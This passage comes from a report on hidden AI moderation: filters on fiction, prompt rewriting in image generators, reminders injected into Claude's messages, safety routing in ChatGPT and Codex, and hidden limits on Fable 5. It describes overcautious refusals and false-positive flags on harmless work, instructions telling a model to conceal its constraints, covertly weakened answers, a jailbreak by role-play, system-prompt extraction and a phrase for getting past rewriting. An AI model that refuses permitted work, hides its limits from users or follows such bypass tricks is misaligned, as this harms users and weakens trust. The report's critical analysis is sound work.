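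The other good argument is that people can use fiction to get real instructions. In 2023, people got a chatbot to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to work in a napalm factory. The recipe would have been just as usable if they had asked for it as part of a novel.

A comedian in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) argues that tools need less moderation because writers moderate themselves and won't use "the bad stuff". This is a fair argument for cruel jokes, which can't hurt an audience until someone tells them, but not for a dangerous recipe requested for a story, since the person asking may want only the recipe.

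Neither argument supports blocking violence in general, which caused most of the flags in the television audit. Nobody can use a sword fight as instructions. A filter could instead look for details that would work in real life, such as quantities and reaction steps. A thriller rarely needs them, since readers will believe a character made a bomb without learning how.

Companies also have to weigh the harm a filter prevents against what happens after a flag. Latitude could reasonably accept many false positives if the player lost only one sentence each time. It needed to be much surer before banning the player or opening their private stories, but at first it used the same unreliable flags for all three.

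### Current rules on adult fiction

AI Dungeon's rules are now among the more permissive. It doesn't moderate private single-player stories, and players can change the default "Safe" setting. The AI still won't write content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, but hitting that limit has no consequences for the player and doesn't lead to human review. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several continuations and delivers one that passes the filter. Players see a message only if none passes, so they usually won't know when the game has discarded one. Because the limit is so narrow, few players are likely to lose a scene they wanted. Published stories must follow stricter community rules.

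NovelAI went further. Gao and colleagues left it out of their Reddit study because they found that it enforced almost no moderation.

General-purpose tools were stricter in late 2024, when Gao and colleagues collected their policies. All 14 except NovelAI prohibited sexual or violent material that they considered unsuitable for everyone, and many of the rules did not distinguish fiction from other text. You.com, for instance, banned "gratuitous violence, cruelty, abuse, sex or gore", so a horror writer would have to guess what counted as gratuitous.

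In March 2026, OpenAI delayed its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT to work on higher priorities, according to a Guardian report cited in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). Since December 2025, Google's terms for AI Studio have described the service as intended for developers and "not for consumer use", as users in the forum thread discovered. People who write fiction there as a hobby therefore have a weaker claim to be legitimate users, although the terms give no reason for a filter to erase a finished answer.

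*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, proposes letting adults choose reduced moderation instead of having companies ban all depictions of sex or violence. Gao and colleagues also favour adjustable filters. To guard against abuse by minors and malicious users, they would add parental controls and offer the looser settings only to people with no record of misuse.

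## Image generators and chatbots that reword or add to prompts

Writers who set off a content filter usually lose a scene, but people who make images more often get a picture slightly different from the one they asked for, because the service has reworded their prompt. Companies reword prompts to improve the pictures, to keep real people out of them, and to vary the people who do appear. One rewrite often serves several of these aims, so it is hard to tell how much of what users lose is due to safety.

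### Words added to DALL-E 2 prompts

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, to a limited group in April 2022. Critics soon complained that it usually showed chief executives as white men. On 18 July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced "a new technique" for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's tests, the technique made users 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting figure, but it can't have been much above 8%, since 12 times 8% is 96%.

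OpenAI also didn't explain how the technique worked. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how users found out the same day. Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "black". OpenAI had been adding such words to the end of some prompts, so the model drew them as the text of the sign.

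Other people got similar results. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a stick figure in front of a text sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Image models of the time rarely produced readable words that weren't in the prompt, so the caption was unlikely to be a coincidence. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, in proportions based on the world's population.

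Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", and the model itself was indeed no less biased than before. But a user who typed "firefighter" with nobody particular in mind lost very little, and users as a group got a fairer range of firefighters. The method does more harm when a prompt leaves out someone's race because the context already implies it, as Google found in 2024.

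### What ChatGPT rewrote for DALL-E 3

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI went from adding a few words to rewriting the whole prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT expands vague requests into detailed ones because these give better pictures. In the same step, ChatGPT removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms, and gives people specific attributes such as ethnicity. The table shows some results, including one from tests that Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, ran on DALL-E 3 and one from OpenAI's guide for developers, *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*

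| The user's request | What DALL-E 3 received | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii | "A political leader" on the same beach | Leave out a public figure |
| LeBron James as a jockey | "A professional basketball player as a jockey" | Leave out a public figure |
| A group of rich people | "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", with a mansion and a sunset | Diversity and detail |
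| An endless grid of cubes | The same grid with an angle of view, lighting and a medium | Detail |

Replacing names was only one of OpenAI's defences against pictures of public figures. OpenAI tested 500 prompts from an early trial that had seemed likely to produce such pictures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system blocked another 29.0%, so 62.8% produced no picture. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced a picture without one. Some prompts in that last group hadn't clearly asked for a public figure, so at most 36.5% of the prompts gave users a stand-in for a public figure they wanted.

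Diversity rewriting also affected people whose requests broke no rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, the rewritten version of a prompt about a kingdom of tiny potato kings adds "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin" and a freckled young white woman to the crowd of potatoes. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park also changed the park behind him. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning and may not match what a user wants.

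The rewriting was also inconsistent. Baum and Villasenor found that ChatGPT added "diverse" when they asked for "a group of rich people" but not when they asked for "rich people". Even with the longer phrase, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed people with a range of skin tones. When they asked 20 times for "a successful person", every picture showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young.

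OpenAI had expected some of this. It tested several rewriting methods on how well they followed its guidelines, and the one it released scored 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI chose the simpler method partly because it was faster. Users therefore risked having their prompts altered without reliably getting the diversity that was supposed to justify the changes.

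Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, named the practice after shadow banning, in which a social network lets someone post but hides the posts from other people. In shadow prompting, a user can ask for something the rules forbid, but the service quietly changes the request before it reaches the model. Salvaggio recognises that this hinders abuse, since people can't easily work around a change they don't know about. It also hinders researchers, who mostly study closed models by comparing the results of different prompts. He had used this method to find that DALL-E 2 would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women, which he could notice because the service visibly refused one of the requests.

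### The revised prompt as a notice

Shadow prompting was less hidden in DALL-E 3 than in DALL-E 2, because people who looked for the rewritten prompt could often find it. Developers using the model through OpenAI's API received the rewritten prompt in a field called `revised_prompt`, but they couldn't turn the rewriting off. A user in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model rewrites prompts "for safety reasons, and to add more detail".

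As a workaround, OpenAI suggested that developers begin a prompt with "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and then tell the rewriter to add nothing. Anyone who just wanted their own words used had to pretend to be running a test, and the user who shared the tip reported that it didn't always work.

Some of the changes ruined the picture. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer describes asking for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewriter changed this to "An emblem that depicts the concept of openness and artificial intelligence", and the developer got a green coin with a dollar sign, probably because of the rule about describing brands generically. The developer could at least see the revised prompt and tell where the request had gone wrong, unlike Yahoo's users when "medieval" became "medireview".

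Microsoft, which sold DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service, was more explicit about the safety purpose. Its *Prompt transformation* says the default rewriting includes guidance meant to reduce requests for trademarked characters, public figures, sex, violence, hate and self-harm.

As of 2026, OpenAI's chat models still automatically revise developers' image prompts and return the new wording in `revised_prompt`. OpenAI says the revision is "for improved performance". That description no longer mentions safety as a reason, though safety may still play a part.

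A revision can settle something the user left open. In OpenAI's own example, the request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A user who had imagined the scarf on the cat could see the change in `revised_prompt`. But OpenAI's sample programs save only the picture, so an app copied from them would never show its users the revision.

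OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that developers can also send a prompt straight to an image model. This should avoid the chat model's revision, but the image model may still fill in details. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting that controls how much the newest models plan before they draw. OpenAI ran one prompt about a football team's victory at three levels of this setting. The prompt didn't mention a trophy, but the model drew one with a crown on it at the lowest level and one with a laurel wreath on it at the middle level. Since the model makes these choices while planning the picture, there may be no rewritten prompt to show anyone.

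OpenAI has relaxed the rule behind the most obvious substitutions. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, it lifted its general block on pictures of adult public figures, as Willison noted from the system card. A request for LeBron James as a jockey no longer had to be changed to one for an unnamed basketball player.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users were posting Gemini's pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, medieval British kings of historically unlikely ancestry, and American Founding Fathers of several races. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

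Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into a prompt before passing it to the image model. Some of the evidence came from people who persuaded Gemini to reveal its instructions. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* says that one of them, Peter Gostev, shared his method about two weeks before the pause. Models sometimes invent instructions when asked for them, so a revealed prompt is weak evidence by itself. But the revealed instructions closely match the pictures, and OpenAI had already added terms to prompts in the same way.

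This was a serious failure for a teacher who wanted an illustration for a lesson on Nazi Germany. The teacher hadn't mentioned race because "1943 German soldier" already implied it, but a rule that checks only for missing racial terms would treat race as unspecified. The resulting picture also concealed the racism the lesson was about. Ars Technica cites The Verge's point that some of these images in effect erased the history of discrimination.

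Gemini also refused some requests outright. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who asked for an image of a white family. Gemini replied that it couldn't generate images that specify ethnicity or race, but when the user asked for an image of a Black family, it generated one.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in the company's official explanation on 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan added that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image.

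Raghavan's account is candid about the results, but "tuning" could mean either training the model differently or changing the user's prompt, and he never mentions added words. A user who read the apology would not learn whether Google had edited their request. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures. In a post that The Decoder quotes, the programmer John Carmack instead argued that companies should publish the instructions and filters that guide their models.

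Developers could vary the people in pictures without inserting words into prompts. McKay reports that Adobe based the mix of people on the location in a user's profile, unless the prompt specified an ethnicity. That would have helped the user who asked for a white family, but not the teacher, whose prompt named no ethnicity. Ars Technica suggested exempting historical subjects. This would have prevented the most embarrassing pictures, but a street scene in present-day Reykjavik or Tokyo raises much the same difficulty.

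People caught Gemini's error quickly because they knew roughly what a German soldier looked like in 1943. Fewer would have noticed a similar error in a picture of a court or army they had never studied.

### Measuring what a revision costs

These cases show that rewriting can spoil a picture, but not how much it harms users on average. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this for one task in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they paid people online to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, drawn from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8, so they had good reason to try hard. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

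Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know that software might change their words. The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and compared them with the target image using CLIP, a model that represents each image as a vector, or list of numbers. Similar images have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the images are.

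Compared with DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 raised the average similarity by 0.0164 when it mostly left prompts alone, but by only 0.0069 when GPT-4 revised them. Revision therefore removed more than half of the better model's advantage:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 58%

With this many participants, the true figure probably lies between 40% and 76%. The advantage was only about 0.19 standard deviations to begin with, so revision reduced it by roughly 0.11. Someone who made a single picture might not notice a difference of that size.

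When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084. Most of the remaining 0.0079 gain came from participants learning to write for the better model, for instance by giving longer descriptions. Automatic prompt revision lowered similarity by 0.0095, slightly more than participants gained from that learning.

One likely reason is that people learn to write prompts by trial and error. A participant who changes "blue door" to "dark blue door" needs to see what that change did. If GPT-4 also adds a cobbled street and evening light, the participant can't tell which words changed the picture. Jahani and colleagues read some of the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning. They didn't test which changes made the results worse or report whether participants in the revised group learned more slowly.

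The comparison probably understates the loss, because GPT-4 still rewrote some prompts in the group meant to have no revision. But copying a picture is an unusually hard test for a rewriter. Someone who types "a banana" and wants an attractive picture may well prefer GPT-4's version.

GPT-4's revisions were mainly meant to improve the pictures, so the 58% does not measure the effect of safety rewriting. OpenAI's rewriter also applied safety rules, but stock images of offices and buildings would seldom involve a public figure or violence. A rewriter that changed only risky prompts would leave most people's requests alone, but it could do much more harm to the few users it did affect, like the developer who wanted a logo and got a coin. The experiment does show that well-meant revisions can make a better model considerably less useful when the rewriter's purpose differs from the user's. This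 is quite likely with a safety rewriter, which is meant to prevent some of what users ask for.

### Reminders inside the user's message

Chatbot companies have tended to leave the user's words in place and add their own. The method goes back to an experiment that Xie and colleagues published in 2023. They put each user's message between two reminders telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. This technique, which they called a self-reminder, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, from 67.21% to 19.34%.

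That is a large effect for two or three sentences that any developer can add without retraining the model. But the reminder also surrounds harmless messages, and the XSTest results for Self-Reminder showed that it makes models refuse more of the harmless messages that look dangerous. A company could spare most users this problem by adding a reminder only when a classifier flags the message.

In 2024, users of Anthropic's Claude reported signs that text was being added to their prompts. When they asked Claude to repeat everything in their latest message, its reply sometimes included sentences they hadn't written. One was an instruction to answer ethically and without sexual content, "and do not mention this constraint". Another was an instruction to be very careful not to reproduce copyrighted material such as song lyrics or sections of books.

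Different people obtained the same wording from separate conversations with Claude, which is hard to explain unless the text was really there. Claude could still have invented it, as Gemini could have invented its instructions, but Anthropic's later system prompts make the reports more credible because they name an ethics reminder and an intellectual property reminder.

The instruction not to mention the constraint matters most to a legitimate user. If a classifier wrongly flagged a nurse's request for a leaflet on contraception, Claude might write something evasive about healthy relationships, and if the nurse asked why, Claude would have been instructed not to give the real reason. The copyright reminder could cause similar trouble for a poet who pastes in her own poem and asks for a corrected copy. Because the added text sits inside the user's message, Claude might also treat it as part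 of the nurse's request and answer as if she had asked for a leaflet without sexual content. Nobody has published figures on how often any of this happened.

In 2025 users found a much longer addition, the long-conversation reminder. It told Claude to assess people's ideas critically instead of praising them, to avoid emojis, and to stay clear about when it was playing a role. It also told Claude to look for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and to share any concerns openly. Anthropic had a good reason for this, since chatbots that agree with everything can reinforce a delusion, and this is most likely in very long conversations.

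Length is a crude trigger, however, because the reminder also reached people like a novelist on the tenth chapter or a programmer fixing a large project. Some users complained that Claude suddenly became cold or suggested that they might need help while they were discussing ordinary work. Their complaints don't show how common this was, but a user who saw Claude's tone change mid-conversation without notice could reasonably have thought that something they had just written caused it.

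Anthropic is now more open about the practice. Since late 2025, its published system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's own apps, have listed six kinds of reminder or warning. Five cover images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations, and the sixth is a general "system warning". Anthropic tells Claude to follow the long-conversation reminder if it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally. This should help the novelist if Claude judges relevance well.

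Putting company text in a user's message creates a security problem, because a user can type a fake reminder and claim it comes from Anthropic. In the same instructions, Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, and that it should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message that pushes it to act against its values.

Users can learn from the published list that Anthropic may add text to their messages. But the list names the reminders without including their wording, and users can't tell from it when Claude has received one. In 2026 Anthropic went back to concealment in one area, when it announced "prompt modification" as one of the hidden limits on Fable 5's AI development work.

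## Messages sent to a different model in ChatGPT and Codex

A service can also leave a message unchanged but send it to a different model. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT from September 2025 and in Codex, its coding agent, from February 2026. At first most users got no notice of the switch, so they couldn't easily tell that the answer had changed, just as people can't when a service rewords their prompts.

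### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's paying subscribers can pick a model from a menu. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router, software that sent individual messages to a more cautious model if they touched on certain subjects. A later message on another subject could go back to the model the subscriber had picked.

In a blog post on 2 September, OpenAI had described such routing as help for people in "acute distress". According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o, a model many users were attached to, so agreeable that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. A person in crisis may well prefer a model that agrees with them, so OpenAI could reasonably decide not to leave the choice of model to the user.

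Users discovered the router on 27 September. The technical data behind each reply included the name of the model that wrote it, and for some messages this was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI hadn't documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and found switches after messages that showed no distress. One was "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" (the user's name for ChatGPT).

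Lex also found two nearly identical requests that went to different models. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the normal model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concludes that the router reacted to affection, not risk. The example fits that conclusion, but it is a single pair from one user's conversations. Lex also focused on messages that had caused a switch, so the analysis doesn't show how many friendly messages stayed with the normal model.

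The Decoder reported that questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness caused a switch, as affection did, and that a second router model seemed to handle prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the router on 28 September in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He described the subjects as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. He also promised that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked".

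This is a weak form of notice, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The router also handles the question separately, as a new message, so ChatGPT could correctly name the currently active model and the user would still not know which one wrote the previous reply. A question phrased as one about ChatGPT's nature might itself cause a switch.

Subscribers objected to the secrecy and to being unable to turn the router off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". He compares the users' complaint to having parental controls locked on in a house without children, though he accepts that OpenAI has a responsibility to vulnerable users. That responsibility is a fair reason to refuse an off switch, since people in crisis could use it too. It justifies the secrecy less well, because OpenAI could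 have kept the router and shown the model's name beside each reply.

In his statement, Turley offered neither a label nor an off switch. A later change addresses part of the complaint about parental controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules on subjects such as emotional reliance and romantic roleplay for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. Adults should therefore face fewer restrictions meant for teenagers, if OpenAI predicts their age correctly. The same document describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, so a reply may now depend on more than the user's current message.

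Almost a year after the router appeared, users were still unsure which model they were getting. In an August 2026 forum post, *Three possible bugs*, a subscriber reported choosing the Pro model and apparently getting GPT-5.5 mini. Nothing in the post suggests that a safety system was responsible, and the subscriber could only ask whether anyone else had seen this.

### Codex requests that looked like cyberattacks

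OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. A model at that level could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended systems, or find and exploit serious flaws automatically. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either but couldn't rule it out, so it sent some risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2 instead.

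OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for both GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 in eleven of its simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in ten and GPT-5.2 in seven. The fallback to GPT-5.2 therefore took some ability away from attackers, though far from all of it, and took the same ability away from defenders.

OpenAI chose which requests to reroute with the help of a monitor that worked in two steps:

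1. A fast classifier checked whether the text was about cybersecurity at all. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such text.
2. A slower reasoning model sorted that text by risk. "Low risk dual use" covered educational and other legitimate work that someone could misuse. "High risk dual use" covered work such as complex exploits and large-scale scanning. "Harmful actions" covered things like stealing passwords or data from other people's systems.

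The monitor was meant to catch the last two categories. On a deliberately difficult test set, its second step caught 77.8% of the prompts in those categories with a precision of 37.1%, so about 63 of every 100 prompts it flagged were less risky than it had rated them. It caught 88.8% of the model's replies in those categories with a precision of 24.1%, so about 76 of every 100 flags were wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted low precision to catch more, and that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent low-risk use".

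Those error rates don't carry over directly to live traffic. OpenAI tested on borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, and most real requests are easier to classify. But dangerous requests are much rarer in real use, which lowers the share of flags that are correct. Even a correct flag could affect a legitimate user, because penetration testers, hired by companies to attack their own systems, do "high risk dual use" work with permission.

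OpenAI also kept a record of flags for each account. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent. A developer could then get the weaker model even for a request to rename a button. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety*, its early guide to the system, that it planned to check individual requests instead "in most cases".

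According to the guide, OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". The guide gives no number, so nobody outside the company can judge that claim. The share of traffic is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show how the effect is divided among users. If OpenAI rerouted every request from one account in a thousand, and those accounts were as active as the rest, only 0.1% of traffic would be affected, but those users would have lost the newer model completely.

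### When Codex users got a notice

Codex users got notices only after some of them had found the switch themselves. On 12 February, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a subscriber to its Pro plan posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News. Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt different that afternoon, so the subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the replies came from GPT-5.2. The slowdown was a useful clue because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had advertised the new model as 25% faster.

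Some of the rerouting at that time apparently came from a bug that flagged accounts by mistake. OpenAI seems to have fixed it soon afterwards, and most of those users got GPT-5.3-Codex back without doing anything. But the Hacker News subscriber reported being rerouted again even after verifying their identity with OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's early guide, notices began in a test version of Codex's command-line program, and other versions were to get them "in the next few days". By the end of April, Vaughan described a notice in both the command-line program and the app, and a model name in the logs. Codex users then had roughly the information Anthropic gives people when Claude Fable 5 visibly falls back to another model, whereas the February subscriber had to read raw logs to learn that the model had changed.

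### Harmless work that users report as flagged

Many Codex users have since complained about flags on harmless work. Their accounts are unverified. They include:

- a developer who was reorganising the user interface of their own program
- an entrant in a machine-learning competition who was working with ONNX, a file format for models
- someone building a window with buttons for yt-dlp, a video downloader, and using their own browser cookies
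- a web developer who wrote *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* after what they described as ordinary HTML and CSS work

Vaughan collected the first three from GitHub, where Codex users report faults. In the first case, someone working with OpenAI thanked the user and said the report would help "tune our classifier". This reply suggests that OpenAI found the error plausible, but doesn't confirm it.

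Users often blame particular words. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists "token", "secrets", "scan" and "sync" as suspects. But users can't inspect the classifier, and research on refused defensive work found that single words predicted refusals poorly. Vaughan also reports that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after users logged out. This fits OpenAI's description of tracking accounts, and it means that a warning may not be caused by the task the user is working on when it appears. The developer who was reorganising an interface might have triggered the monitor days earlier with something else.

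A separate failure in July 2026 affected Guardian, the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions in Codex. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* describes how Guardian began treating ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft after OpenAI changed the reviewer's instructions on 9 July. Developers reported the blocked uploads, and OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July.

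### Stricter checks on GPT-6

OpenAI's newer rules rely more on openly stopping work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a `cyber_policy` error and a temporary loss of access for developers who use its specialist cybersecurity models through the API. If a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, one person's flagged requests can cut off access for the whole company, including users who did nothing wrong. Anyone who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

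GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level, which is above "High". It can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some checks look for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. If one of these checks pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

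OpenAI said it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would stop defenders from doing some legitimate work to fix security flaws. OpenAI's tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests, but the company ran them without the safeguards outside the model that users encounter in the live product. Anthropic also left out such safeguards when it measured refusals by Fable 5.1.

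One of Astra's safeguards could be harder to detect than a change of model. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. The same model still answers, so a user who looked up its name in the logs, as the Codex subscriber did in February, would see no change. OpenAI disclosed this setting in its announcement but didn't say there whether it tells affected users. A wrongly flagged user might assume that everyone gets the same refusals.

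Rerouting also continues. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice from November 2026, users may see a message that a request went to a fallback model.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's main remedy for people doing legitimate security work is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. A flagged user who joined was supposed to get GPT-5.3-Codex back.

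Typing a claim to work in security didn't help the student defenders. A verified identity is harder to fake than such a claim, and it gives OpenAI a known person to hold responsible for misuse, but it doesn't prove what that person intends. OpenAI acknowledges that some attackers may get through, so it continues to monitor the people it approves.

In April 2026 OpenAI added further tiers to the programme for people willing to prove more about themselves, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. In August it introduced two levels called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, and individuals can't apply for it.

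OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models at each level completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model available only with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused nearly everything in this test. The test is weak evidence of Blue's value for ordinary defensive work, which is what OpenAI recommends it for.

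Blue does less for people who use the newest models. The table follows OpenAI's rules as of November 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses less security work, but only if the user or company has turned on Daybreak.

| Model | Safeguards without approval | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
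| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

An independent researcher who passes every check can therefore either use GPT-6.2 with the same safeguards as everyone else or go back to an older model that refuses less. OpenAI is working on extending Blue to Astra.

The checks are also demanding. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. They must also turn on stricter account security, which disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. These protections are sensible because a thief who took over the account could use it to help build attacks, but they are a lot to ask of someone who only wants to analyse a suspicious file.

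Some people can't qualify whatever they do. A 17-year-old who practises for security competitions is too young, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. If a check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain the result. Vaughan also cites a user whose flagged account couldn't get through verification, although verification was the recommended way to deal with the flags.

Others don't want to identify themselves. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user objected to giving a government ID and a video selfie to Persona, an outside identity-checking company, when they were already paying OpenAI $2,400 a year. Someone who refuses can still use OpenAI's general models with standard safeguards, but their work is more likely to be interrupted and they can't get Blue's reduced refusals.

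Approved users can later lose access. In August 2026, users in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported losing access without warning. One had been approved for more than a month, applied again on the advice of support staff, and was then told their account was ineligible. OpenAI has since apologised for a fault in its verification process. It says it corrected the fault "and removed access" from the affected accounts, which could mean that the fault had given some users access by mistake. Even if it did, those users had started to rely on tools that OpenAI then took away.

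Trusted Access also doesn't suit some users who are flagged by mistake. OpenAI asks applicants what security work they do, and a web designer flagged for editing HTML doesn't do any. The designer needs OpenAI to correct the flag, not grant special permission. Checking individual requests instead of accounts, as OpenAI proposed in February, would help more because a mistaken flag would affect only one answer.

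## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system weakened answers to requests that seemed to be about building a frontier language model, without switching models or telling the user. This left no trace for users to find, unlike OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests, where a determined user could find the other model's name in the logs. Anthropic disclosed the practice on page 13 of a 319-page system card. AI researchers began objecting within hours, and the company gave up the secrecy the next day.

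Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has added classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's output) and frontier AI development. At launch, Anthropic hid only the limits on AI development. In the other areas, its apps passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and were supposed to tell the user.

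Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, so a rival laboratory that does so isn't a legitimate user. But many people who train models are legitimate users. In a post that Willison shared, Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, said he had trained his own models to search and rank the app's results. He couldn't tell where ordinary product work ended and "frontier" development began.

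### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage in the system card, but Willison quotes the original version. The original version lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as examples of the methods but doesn't explain when Anthropic would use each.

Prompt modification is input rewriting. If an engineer asked how to split a training run across a thousand chips, the system might add an instruction to stick to textbook generalities. The engineer would see only the original question and a bland answer.

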